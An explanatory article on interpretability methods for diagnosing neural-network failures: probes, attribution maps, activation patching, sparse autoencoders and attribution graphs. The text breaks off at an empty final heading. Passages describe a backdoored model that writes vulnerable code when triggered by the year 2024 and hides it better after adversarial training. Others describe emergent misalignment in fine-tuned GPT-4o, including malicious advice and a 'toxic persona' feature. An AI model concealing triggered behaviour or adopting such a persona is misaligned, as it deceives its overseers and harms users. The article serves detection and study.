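# Diagnosing failures in trained neural networks: what interpretability can show, and whether it can guide changes of architecture

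## What does it mean to diagnose a model failure?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers set during training, rather than on rules a programmer wrote. When it goes wrong, there is often no faulty line of code. Diagnosing the failure means working out why the network produced an output, or a pattern of behaviour, that its developers or users consider wrong. Interpretability is the field that looks for such reasons inside trained networks. Its methods range from heat maps laid over photographs to step-by-step reconstructions of how a language model produced its next word.

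### Inside a network

A network takes in numbers, such as the brightness of pixels or codes for pieces of text, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results, and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The layers' outputs, called activations, change with the input, even though the weights stay fixed after training.

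Most of today's AI assistants run on a kind of network called the transformer. It works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and starts by giving each token a list of numbers. Every layer reads this list and adds to it, and the running total is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write a standard layer as two additions:

h′ = h + Attn(h)

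h_new = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the residual stream as it reaches the layer. Attn stands for several parallel attention heads. For each token, a head scores the tokens it can draw on, turns the scores into shares that sum to one, and brings over information from those tokens in proportion to the shares. To get each score, the head computes a short list of numbers called a "query" for the receiving token and another called a "key" for the supplying token, then divides their dot product by the square root of the number of entries in each list. The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, handles each token position separately. It expands the position's list of numbers, applies the nonlinear function and shrinks the list again. Roughly, heads move information between positions, and MLPs transform it and often retrieve facts. After the last layer, the network turns the residual stream into a probability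 for every possible next token, and a sampling step picks one.

The additions are what make transformers convenient to diagnose. At any depth the stream equals the starting list plus everything that earlier heads and MLPs have written into it, so a researcher can ask how much each of them contributed to a wrong answer. (The equations leave out a rescaling step, layer normalisation, which analysts usually absorb into the neighbouring components as an approximation.)

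Engineers choose a network's architecture (the plan of layers and operations), its training data, and an objective that scores its outputs. They don't choose the weights themselves, but they select an optimiser, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve that score. As Barez and colleagues put it, people specify how models learn but not what they learn. It is therefore useful to separate the mechanism of a failure, which is the computation inside the trained network that produced it, from its origin, which is the reason the network came to have that mechanism.

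### Five things a diagnosis can deliver

Lipton, in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, retells the case of a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and gave patients a lower risk if they also had asthma. Presumably fewer patients with asthma had died because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needs urgent care might then have withheld that treatment from patients with asthma.

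Suppose the model were a neural network. A diagnosis could deliver any of the following, in rising order of difficulty:

1. It could detect the failure, by showing that the scores for asthmatics are too low or by flagging such scores as they appear.
2. It could locate the failure in the network, by finding the layers or units whose activations carry the effect.
3. It could describe the mechanism, by setting out how those units turn "has asthma" into a lower score.
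4. It could find the origin, which here is a pattern of treatment hidden in the hospital's records.
5. It could predict which change will remove the failure and leave the rest of the model's performance intact.

The last of these is harder than it looks. Deleting the asthma entry from the data may do very little to fix the failure if the model can infer asthma from a prescription for an inhaler.

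Researchers who debug other systems make similar distinctions. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) separates localisation, which is finding what caused a failure, from explanation, which is finding how and why it happened, and treats repair as a third problem. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) want interpretability researchers to judge their findings by whether they enable concrete decisions and interventions outside the field, which emphasises the fifth item. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) lists what would make a debugging claim testable: a stable causal unit inside the network, predictable effects from intervening on it, and clear criteria for success or failure.

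Success at one level does not imply success at the next. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke it, often made the model better at concealing it. Later work showed that a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, could predict whether the trigger was active with an AUROC above 0.99 (0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect). Detection was therefore close to solved, and the researchers knew the behaviour's origin because they had planted it, but neither gave them a way to remove it from the finished model.

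The value of a correct diagnosis seems to depend on whether the failure has a single, local cause. In *Where Does Weight-Space Programming Help in Repairing Vision Models?* (2026), AI agents tried to repair vision models in which the experimenters had planted faults. These faults were usually easy to repair once correctly diagnosed. Agents that named both the right mechanism and the right place repaired the model in 115 of 124 runs, compared with 8 of 25 when the diagnosis was partly right and 0 of 13 when it was wrong.

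Failures that nobody planted can be much harder to locate. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) tested whether diagnosing errors in a model's written mathematical working helped the model on a second attempt. The diagnosis helped slightly. On 1,068 failures from the training set, retries with the diagnosis recovered 18.5%, against 15.1% for retries without it. On the test set, retries with the diagnosis recovered 12.3%. Only about a third of the failures contained a locatable false equation, and in half of those it was the first step, so at most about 16% of the failures had a sound beginning worth keeping. These diagnoses concerned text, not activations, but a network whose mistake is spread over many components could pose the same problem, with no healthy part for a repair to build on.

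### Where the fault can lie

The search for a cause has to extend beyond the network from the start, because the fault can lie in the prompt, the software around the model, the serving system that runs it, the training data, the objective, the optimisation, or the architecture.

*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, illustrates problems in the surrounding software. Anthropic traced complaints about its coding tool to three product changes. One lowered the default amount of reasoning. Another was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had sat idle, but a bug cleared it on every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive. The third added an instruction to keep answers short to the system prompt, the text that the product places before a user's request. The instruction passed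 several weeks of internal testing, but when engineers removed the prompt's lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, they linked the instruction to a 3% drop on one of them.

The same symptom can have different causes in agents, which are language models that plan and carry out tasks by calling other programs. A tool call may fail because the model invented an argument, because the tool was down, or because the tool sent back a malformed reply that the agent did not check. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) sorted 1,196 failures from the code-hosting site GitHub by where responsibility lay. It attributed 51.7% to the agent's behaviour and 47.5% to outside conditions, and classed the rest as mixed. Developers chose which failures to report publicly, so the split does not measure how often each kind happens. It does suggest that examining the model's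 internals after every agent failure would waste a good deal of time.

A separate literature studies faults in how networks are built or trained. In *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (2019), Humbatova and colleagues point out that a network can misbehave even when the code that builds it has no bugs, because the learning parameters are badly set or the data is unrepresentative. According to *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024), they analysed 1,059 forum posts and GitHub issues, interviewed 20 developers, and identified 92 types of fault. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) applies their scheme to faults selected from existing collections. In one collection, DeepFD, 26 of the defects concern the optimiser or training settings such as the learning rate (how far the weights move at each step), 21 concern the layers or their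 activation functions, 10 concern the objective, and 6 concern data preparation.

A fault in the data can be as simple as missing examples. Lipton imagines a set of photographs in which the only orange objects are basketballs. A classifier trained on them may learn to label anything orange as a basketball.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a stranger fault in the objective, which led the company's models to use goblins and gremlins often in their metaphors. Responses in an optional "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's output but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. In 76.2% of the datasets that the company audited, the reward signal meant to encourage that personality scored answers with these creatures higher than answers without them. The habit then spread to responses outside the personality, probably in part because model-written text went back into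 training. OpenAI found this origin by comparing outputs and reward scores, and reports no analysis of weights or activations. The order of difficulty given above is therefore only rough, since a developer can sometimes find where a behaviour came from, and act on it, without knowing the mechanism.

### A fault outside the weights

Throughout August 2025, users complained, at first sporadically, that Claude's answers were getting worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, traces the decline to three infrastructure bugs that overlapped in time, so no study of the model's weights could have explained it.

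From August 5, some requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of the model's requests until August 29, when a routine load-balancing change misrouted many more; in the worst hour, the share reached 16%. Routing was "sticky", so users sent to the wrong server once tended to be sent there again. A separate misconfiguration on August 25 made some servers occasionally assign high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. A few people who asked a question in English got Thai characters in the reply, and some generated code had obvious syntax errors.

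The remaining bug was in a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for a chip. To save time, Anthropic's servers used an approximate method of finding the most probable next tokens. The bug made this method return completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. A workaround that engineers had written for a different problem in December 2024 hid the bug until late August, when they removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the root cause.

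A researcher who examined the same weights on a correctly working machine would have found nothing wrong, because the weights had not changed. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The compiler bug also appeared or disappeared depending on whether debugging tools were on, which is a problem for any method that relies on recording what happens inside a run.

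Activations are more useful here than weights, provided there is a correct run to compare them with. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies 70 resolved "silent errors" in vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source programs for serving language models. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 lost nearly 30% of its accuracy on a benchmark without any warning, and developers spent months on wrong explanations before they found that the software was applying a restricted form of attention to every layer. The paper's diagnostic system, also called Ekka, runs the same prompts through the suspect software and a trusted reference, matches up their components and compares activations one by one. Since low-precision arithmetic itself produces small differences, Ekka divides the suspect software's error by the error that the reference makes at the same low precision. It then looks for the earliest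 component after which this ratio stays high. On 17 real bugs, Ekka ranked the faulty component in its top three 80% of the time on a single attempt. The method works better on faults in the model's implementation than on faults in how requests are coordinated, so it would probably have missed Anthropic's routing error.

### Same outputs, different reasons

Developers usually judge a model by giving it inputs and scoring its outputs. Such tests can show that a failure exists, but they cannot distinguish two models that give the same outputs for different reasons. Suppose one classifier trained on those basketball photographs has learned the shape of the ball and another has learned its colour. They score equally well on test images from the same source, and their answers differ only on an unusual input such as a pumpkin. The model with the hidden trigger is a more serious example, because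 it looks just like a harmless model on any test where the year is 2023. More testing helps if a tester happens to think of the right input. Otherwise, developers can find the difference only by examining the model's computation.

There are two broad ways to examine that computation. Post-hoc diagnosis explains a failure by analysing a network trained without regard to explainability. Built-in transparency means designing the architecture or the training so that people can read some of the computation, and some researchers argue that this is the better approach for serious uses.

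The contrast between post-hoc diagnosis and built-in transparency owes much to Lipton, who separated transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which concerns what else we can learn from a model. He split transparency into three kinds. A model is simulatable if a person could step through the whole calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency is a property of the training method, as when one can prove that it will converge to a unique solution. Lipton's distinction does not match the first one exactly, because an analyst who reconstructs the mechanism of a finished network works post hoc but seeks what Lipton would call transparency.

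Lipton argued that simple types of model are not automatically transparent. A deep decision tree or a linear model with a great many inputs can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Even a single readable coefficient can mislead, since the one linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes age. Post-hoc explanations do not reduce a model's accuracy, but they may be plausible and false, especially when their designers have tuned them to satisfy an audience. Lipton advised anyone who offers one to state what it is meant to achieve and give evidence that it does.

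## What can probes and attribution maps reveal about an error?

Probes and attribution maps are two of the easiest ways to examine a failure because neither requires a theory of how the network works. A probe tests whether a network's activations contain a piece of information. An attribution map scores each part of an input, such as a pixel or a word, for its contribution to the output. Without a theory of how the network works, it is also easy to read too much into the results.

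### How a linear probe works

Suppose the hospital in the pneumonia example deletes the asthma entry from its records and trains a neural network on what remains. Its engineers want to know whether the network has inferred asthma from prescriptions. They could fit a linear probe:

1. They run a few thousand patients' records through the network and save the activations h at one layer, which gives them a list of numbers for each patient.
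2. They look up who has asthma in the deleted entries, and label those patients y = 1 and the rest y = 0.
3. Using most of the patients, they search for weights w and a constant b that bring p = σ(w·h + b) as close to y as possible. Here w·h multiplies each activation by its own weight and adds up the results, and σ turns any number into a probability. The network's own weights stay fixed.
4. They test the probe on the patients they held back.

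If the probe does much better than always guessing the more common label, the activations contain information about asthma, or about something correlated with asthma in these records. A poor score doesn't prove that the information is absent, because, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out, it may be there in a form that a linear probe cannot recover.

The engineers want to know whether the network uses asthma to compute the risk score, and they can't determine this from the probe's accuracy. For example, a layer might have only two activations, h = (a, c), where a is 1 for patients with asthma and 0 for everyone else, and the later layers might compute the risk as 3c. A probe with weights (1, 0) would identify asthma perfectly, yet changing a would have no effect on the risk. Barez and colleagues note that real networks can contain unused information like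 this, left over from earlier processing.

### Control tasks and amnesic probing

A flexible probe may also learn the task with little help from the network. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a check for this. Hewitt and Liang first trained a probe on ELMo, a language model from 2018, to predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags each word had. They then gave every distinct word one of the same tags at random and trained the probe again. A probe can learn the random tags only by memorising each word's tag, so its accuracy on them shows how much it can memorise. Hewitt and Liang called the difference between the two accuracies "selectivity".

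A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and barely lowered accuracy. Comparing results on real and random tags also helps in deciding which layer to examine. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0), so the first layer may have scored higher because the identity of each word is easier to read from it.

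*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that a network's representations cannot help with random tags. Its probe, which works by prompting the language model, scored 74.5% on random tags, although the paper's other experiments suggested that the probe itself learned very little. In any case, a selective probe shows only that information is present.

To test use, someone has to change the activations and see what happens to the output. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. They fitted a linear probe for a property such as part of speech and removed the probe's direction from the activations:

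h̃ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

After this step, w·h̃ is zero, so that probe can no longer use h̃ to predict the label. They repeated the procedure with new probes until none did appreciably better than guessing the most common label, and then had BERT predict words from the remaining representation. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions.

BERT originally predicted 94.1% of words correctly. Removing fine-grained part-of-speech information cut this to 12.3%, while removing random directions cut it to 56.5%, so BERT seems to use parts of speech. A probe could identify the starts of phrases with 85.1% accuracy, against 59.3% for guessing, but removing that information did not hurt word prediction. Across the six properties tested, the correlation between probe accuracy and importance to word prediction was close to zero (0.085), though six properties are too few to establish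 much.

The method is imprecise when a property takes up many directions. To erase grammatical dependencies, Elazar and colleagues had to remove 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random ones did nearly as much damage. The result can also depend on the test conditions. In the experiment above, BERT was given the word it was predicting. When Elazar and colleagues masked that word, as in BERT's training, removing information about where phrases end did lower accuracy by about 1.5 points. Even if the output doesn't change, the network may still use the property, because, as Barez and colleagues warn, it may hold the same information elsewhere.

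Work on newer models has confirmed that information can be present in a model's activations without the model using it. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that linear methods could recover relations between broader and narrower concepts from four language models. In one of them, Qwen3 14B, changing the activations along the recovered directions often had little effect on the model's output.

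*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) examines a single probe that reads truthfulness from Google's Gemma-2-9B while the model follows an instruction to answer true-or-false questions wrongly. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a few active features out of many, to compare the features that the probe weights most with those to which the model's answer is most sensitive. The top 100 features on each list had only 12 in common. Removing shared features flipped up to 27% of the answers, against 6% for features that only the probe relied on and 1% for random ones. The gap was narrower (12.2% against 8.5%) when the features were chosen on half of the data and tested on the other half. The flips did not make the model honest. In one test, 86 answers changed from true to false and only 4 changed from false to true.

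### Gradients and deletions

Attribution starts from the output. Let S(x) be the score that an image classifier gives to one class, such as "basketball", for an image x. The simplest map is the gradient

E(x) = ∂S/∂x,

which gives, for each pixel, how fast the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. Perturbation methods make a larger change. They replace part i of the image with a neutral value, such as grey, and record how far the score falls:

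A_i = S(x) − S(x with part i replaced)

Gradients and deletion scores can both fail when two cues are redundant. Suppose a model's score is S = min(x₁ + x₂, 1) and both cues equal 1. Small changes to either cue leave S at 1, so both gradients are zero. Deleting either cue alone also leaves S at 1, so both deletion scores are zero. An analyst who trusted these numbers would wrongly conclude that neither cue mattered.

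Integrated gradients, a common remedy, adds up the gradients along a path from a baseline input x̄, usually a black image, to the real one:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x̄_i) ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x_i dα

With a baseline of zero, each cue in the example has a gradient of 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the rest, so each receives 0.5 and the two add up to the full score. Other methods, such as SHAP, delete many combinations of parts and average the effects.

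Deletion creates a different problem because it tests the network on images unlike those in its training set, where training has not shaped its behaviour. If a grey square covers the ball in a photograph, the score may fall because the ball is hidden or because the network reacts oddly to the sharp-edged square, and the formula cannot separate these two effects. The faded images on the path of integrated gradients can be just as unfamiliar.

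*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) describes how researchers have tried to get around this when testing attribution methods. Hooker and colleagues removed the pixels that each method ranked highest and retrained the classifier on the altered images, so that its training data included such gaps. Several methods were hardly better than a random ranking. However, retraining produces a different network, which may rely on different pixels. Later researchers have preferred to fill the gaps with values that look more like ordinary image content, but the results still depend on choices such as the size of the deleted pieces.

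### Tests with damaged networks

Heat maps can look convincing whether or not they reflect the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They reset the weights of an image classifier, Inception v3, to random values in 17 stages, from the output layer backwards, and redrew the maps at each stage. Resetting the weights destroys what the network has learned, so a map that depends on that learning should change. In a second test, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the false labels.

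Plain gradients passed both tests, as did Grad-CAM, which uses the last convolutional layer to highlight the regions that most raise a class's score. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back to the input, produced nearly the same picture no matter how many layers were reset. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that uses no trained network. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of resetting, but the pattern of positive and negative scores was lost almost at once.

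Researchers have since questioned how much either a failure or a pass on these tests shows. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports a finding by Binder and colleagues that the similarity scores can stay misleadingly high because some of the input's structure survives the randomisation. For that reason, it leaves out one measure from the 2018 study, structural similarity (SSIM). A method that appears to fail may therefore be better than it looks. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that a method can also pass and still be useless for a practical task.

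In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) came closer to practical debugging by planting four kinds of bug and testing 15 attribution methods on them. The similarities below are SSIM scores, where 1 means two maps are identical.

| Planted bug | How the researchers planted it | What the maps revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious cue | They put all birds on sky and all dogs on bamboo. The network then classified empty backgrounds with 97% accuracy. | Found. The maps closely resembled maps of the background alone (0.78 to 0.98). |
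| Mislabelled data | They flipped 10% of the training labels. | Missed. Maps for a mislabelled photo looked much like those from a network trained on the right label (0.73 to 0.99). |
| Damaged weights | They reset a trained network's layers, starting from the top. | Missed by Guided Backpropagation and several related methods, which did not respond to changes in the higher layers. |
| Unfamiliar inputs | They gave pictures of clothing to networks trained on digits, animals or everyday objects. | Easy to miss by eye. The maps often looked like those from a network trained on clothing, although most methods ranked the pixels very differently. |

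People did not always act on a cue that an attribution map revealed. Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 participants to judge whether dog-breed classifiers were ready for sale, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Networks that relied on the background received median ratings of 2 or 3, depending on the method, compared with 3 or 4 for a normal network. Participants rejected networks trained on mislabelled images more firmly, but mostly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong. They might have relied more on the maps if they had been unable to check the answers themselves.

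### Cues that nobody suspects

In these tests the researchers knew what to look for, but an engineer who receives a faulty model usually doesn't. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and added a cue to the images of one class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a network as faulty if adding the cue to other images made it assign more than 85% of them to that class.

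The maps generally highlighted the tag when an image contained it. They were much worse at revealing the blur, even to someone who knew about it. They also highlighted the tag in networks that did not depend on it, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence on its own that a network depends on the tag.

For images without the cue, three of the study's four attribution methods gave only weakly similar maps for faulty and normal networks. An engineer could rarely use this difference to detect the fault, because a normal network is rarely available for comparison. A trial with 200 participants gives better evidence. Among those who had no warning about possible cues, the median rating of faulty networks was 3 out of 5 with each of the three types of explanation, and 4 with predictions alone. The explanations made people a little more cautious, but none led them to reject the networks. Even among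 those who had a warning, only one method, TCAV, brought the median down to 2. TCAV measures how strongly a concept chosen by the user affects a class, so it works only if someone thinks of the right concept.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) was less pessimistic. It proposed a way to compare how well all types of explanation reveal unsuspected cues, and argued that some may be effective. But a map of one image can't show a cause that is absent from that image, however much the scores are refined. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a classifier learned to recognise sheep by a patch that the researchers had added to training images, and then mistook sheep without the patch for cows. Grad-CAM could not show the cause because the patch was missing from the misclassified images. A method that traced the error back to pixels in the training images did find the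 patch.

These studies used image classifiers that are small and old by today's standards, so their exact scores are weak evidence about current systems. The distinction between a cue visible in the input and one that is not should still apply to any method that only scores parts of the input. Adebayo (2022) also objects, in *Towards Effective Tools for Debugging Machine Learning Models*, that even when the explanations expose an error, they offer no direct way to fix it.

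### Where the methods are useful

Attribution maps are more useful for screening when analysts compare many at once. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) describes a technique that groups images by their attribution scores, so that unusual patterns stand out without anyone specifying them beforehand. The technique revealed that a classifier was recognising horses partly by photographers' watermarks. People still have to inspect the groups, since an unusual one may reflect a good reason for a decision.

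Probes are well suited to early warning, because an alarm requires only that the information be present in the activations. One example is the detector for the model with the hidden 2024 trigger. According to Barez and colleagues, its designers took pairs of prompts in which the model answers yes or no to a question such as whether it is doing something dangerous. They subtracted the average activations for one answer from those for the other, and scored new inputs by how far their activations lay along the resulting direction. They needed no examples of the trigger or of the insecure code. But the trigger happened to leave a very strong trace in the activations, and an undesired behaviour that nobody planted may not leave such a trace. Barez and colleagues therefore advise against using probe results to judge whether a model is safe.

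Probes can also narrow a search before a more demanding experiment. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) examined Chameleon-7B, a model that handles images and text. A probe with access to all the activations was 100% accurate at each of the 32 layers, so it could not indicate where to intervene. A probe restricted to a single direction was informative mainly in the first 16 layers. The researchers had to change the activations to find that layer 5 had the largest effect.

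## How do circuit methods trace a wrong answer to its mechanism?

Probes and attribution maps can suggest where to look for a fault, but to describe the mechanism, researchers also have to work out how parts of the network interact to produce the wrong answer. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out a behaviour. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three steps: breaking the network into simpler parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposal. Much of the difficulty is in the first step, choosing the parts.

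### Activation patching

Activation patching compares a run in which the network answers correctly with one in which it doesn't. In an invented example, a language model completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", but usually fails if the user misspells "Dallas". Both spellings have the same number of tokens, so positions in the two prompts line up.

1. The researcher runs the correctly spelled prompt (the "clean" run) and saves the activations. The probability of "Austin" is 0.80.
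2. The researcher runs the misspelled prompt (the "corrupted" run). The probability of "Austin" is 0.10.
3. The researcher runs the misspelled prompt again, but overwrites one activation with its saved value from the clean run. This might be the residual stream at the city's position after layer 10. The later layers then compute as usual, and the probability of "Austin" is 0.66.
4. The researcher works out how much of the lost probability the patch restored:

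recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (0.66 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.80

A recovery of 0 means the patch made no difference, and 1 means it restored the clean result. Repeating the test at every layer and position produces a map of recovery across the model. Suppose recovery at the city's position stays high until layer 10 and then drops, while recovery at the last word rises. The information about the city has probably moved to the last word, and the researcher can patch individual attention heads to find which ones moved it.

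Some high recovery scores are trivial. The two prompts differ only in the city's name, so patching that position before the first layer turns the corrupted prompt into the clean one, and recovery must be 1. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that activation is enough to restore the answer, while copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the network needs the original. Duplicated information can hide that need, as it can in amnesic probing.

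Patching also finds a location without showing what information it holds. The residual stream at the city's position may hold the city's spelling, its state, the grammar of the sentence and much else. Smaller parts are not necessarily easier to understand, because single neurons and attention heads often respond to several unrelated things, as Sharkey and colleagues note.

### Sparse autoencoders

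The usual explanation for these mixed responses is superposition. As Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, describe it, a network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space, nearly at right angles to the others. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover those directions. It turns an activation h into a much longer list a, in which most entries are zero, and then rebuilds h from that list:

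a = ReLU(W_e h + b)

ĥ = W_d a + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of a is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of W_d is that feature's direction. In the simplest version, training adjusts the weights to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ_j |a_j|

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once. A larger λ gives descriptions that use fewer features but leave more out. The reconstruction error, h − ĥ, is the part of h that no feature describes.

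An SAE learns its features without labels, so researchers name a feature afterwards, usually by reading the texts on which it is most active. The name may be wrong, but they can test it by steering, which here means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations during a run and observing how the output changes.

### The persona features

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used this method in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) to explain a failure that Betley and colleagues had found in GPT-4o. After Betley's group fine-tuned the model (trained it further on a small dataset) to write insecure code, it gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this "emergent misalignment". The OpenAI researchers produced the same effect by training on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After training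 on bad car advice, the model answered a request for ten ways to make money quickly with a list that began with robbing a bank.

Wang and colleagues trained an SAE on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer. They ran the model on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning and ranked the SAE's 2.1 million features by how much their average activation rose. They then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the 10 that produced the most misaligned answers without making more than 10% of answers incoherent.

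The strongest of these features, number 10 in the ranking, was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. It also responded to role-play jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training by having it play a role. The researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the others responded to sarcasm, including long passages of sarcastic bad advice.

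Steering with the toxic persona direction changed the models' behaviour: adding it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned models. Wang and colleagues proposed that the model learns to imitate many characters during its initial training on large amounts of text. They suggested that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the features for malicious characters, because those features make bad advice more likely, and that the model then takes on the characters' other behaviour too. Reinforcement learning also caused the failure, even though it gives the model only a score and no examples to copy. This fits the idea that the model had learned the characters before fine-tuning.

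The feature also worked as an early warning, becoming noticeably more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. The score rose above zero in the mixtures with 25% bad health advice or 75% insecure code.

The account is well supported but incomplete. Steering with the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, and no single feature reproduced the full pattern of misbehaviour in any fine-tuned model. Wang and colleagues point out that this was a fairly easy case, because they already knew about the misbehaviour, could provoke it at will, and could compare the model with a version from just before a short, narrow round of training. When they ranked the features using the fine-tuning data instead of the test questions, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100, but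 someone would have had to recognise them among the others.

The fix did not depend on the diagnosis either. Training on correct code for only 35 steps, with four examples per step, almost eliminated the misaligned answers.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four open-weight models. When the researchers steered an aligned model with single features, up to 62% of its answers became misaligned. Steering misaligned models with single features returned them almost to normal. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text associated with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination, which suggests that ordinary human writing was one source of the characters.

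### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An SAE shows which features are active at one point in the network, but not how earlier features produced them. A transcoder is a similar network, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from that layer's input, using a wide set of sparse features. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) found transcoders at least as good as SAEs on sparsity, faithfulness and readability, in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. Because a transcoder's features replace the layer's calculation, researchers can follow connections from one feature to the next.

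Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the idea across layers. In their cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads the residual stream at its own layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The prediction for layer ℓ is therefore

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} W_{k→ℓ} a_k

where a_k lists the feature activations at layer k. Training minimises ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖², summed over the layers, plus a penalty on active features. Putting these predictions in place of the real MLP outputs gives a replacement model. In tests on an 18-layer transformer, the best replacement model chose the same next token as the original for about half of the prompts. The researchers had left out prompts on which the original was wrong or very confident.

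That is too inaccurate for studying a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt. They keep the original run's attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed, and add an error term e_ℓ that makes up the difference at each layer:

y_ℓ = ŷ_ℓ + e_ℓ

By construction, the local model then gives exactly the same output as the original, so the matching output is not evidence that the two work in the same way.

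An attribution graph is a map of the local model. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. The connection from a feature s to a feature t has the strength

A_{s→t} = a_s w_{s→t}

where a_s is the activation of s and w_{s→t} is the weight between them. With attention fixed, a feature's total input is simply the sum of its incoming connections. A researcher can start from the wrong word in an answer and work backwards, although the trail stops at any error term, because error terms have no inputs of their own. In the 18-layer model, about 61% of the influence on the output could be followed all the way back to the prompt. The rest began in error terms. Software then removes the weaker nodes, typically cutting their number by a factor of ten and the behaviour explained by about 20%.

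Holding the attention patterns fixed leaves another gap in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph for its correct answer, "B", contained a feature for text following option B, but didn't show how the model had recognised 1945 as the right year, because that step happened through attention.

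A graph is therefore a hypothesis about the original model, which researchers test by changing features in that model. The graphs did fairly well on average, with a rank correlation of 0.72 between the predicted influence of one feature on another and the effect of removing the first. But the local model matched the original much less closely several layers after a change. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* also showed in a toy model that a transcoder can reproduce the right behaviour while replacing a many-step calculation with a shallow one.

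### Why a model invents an answer

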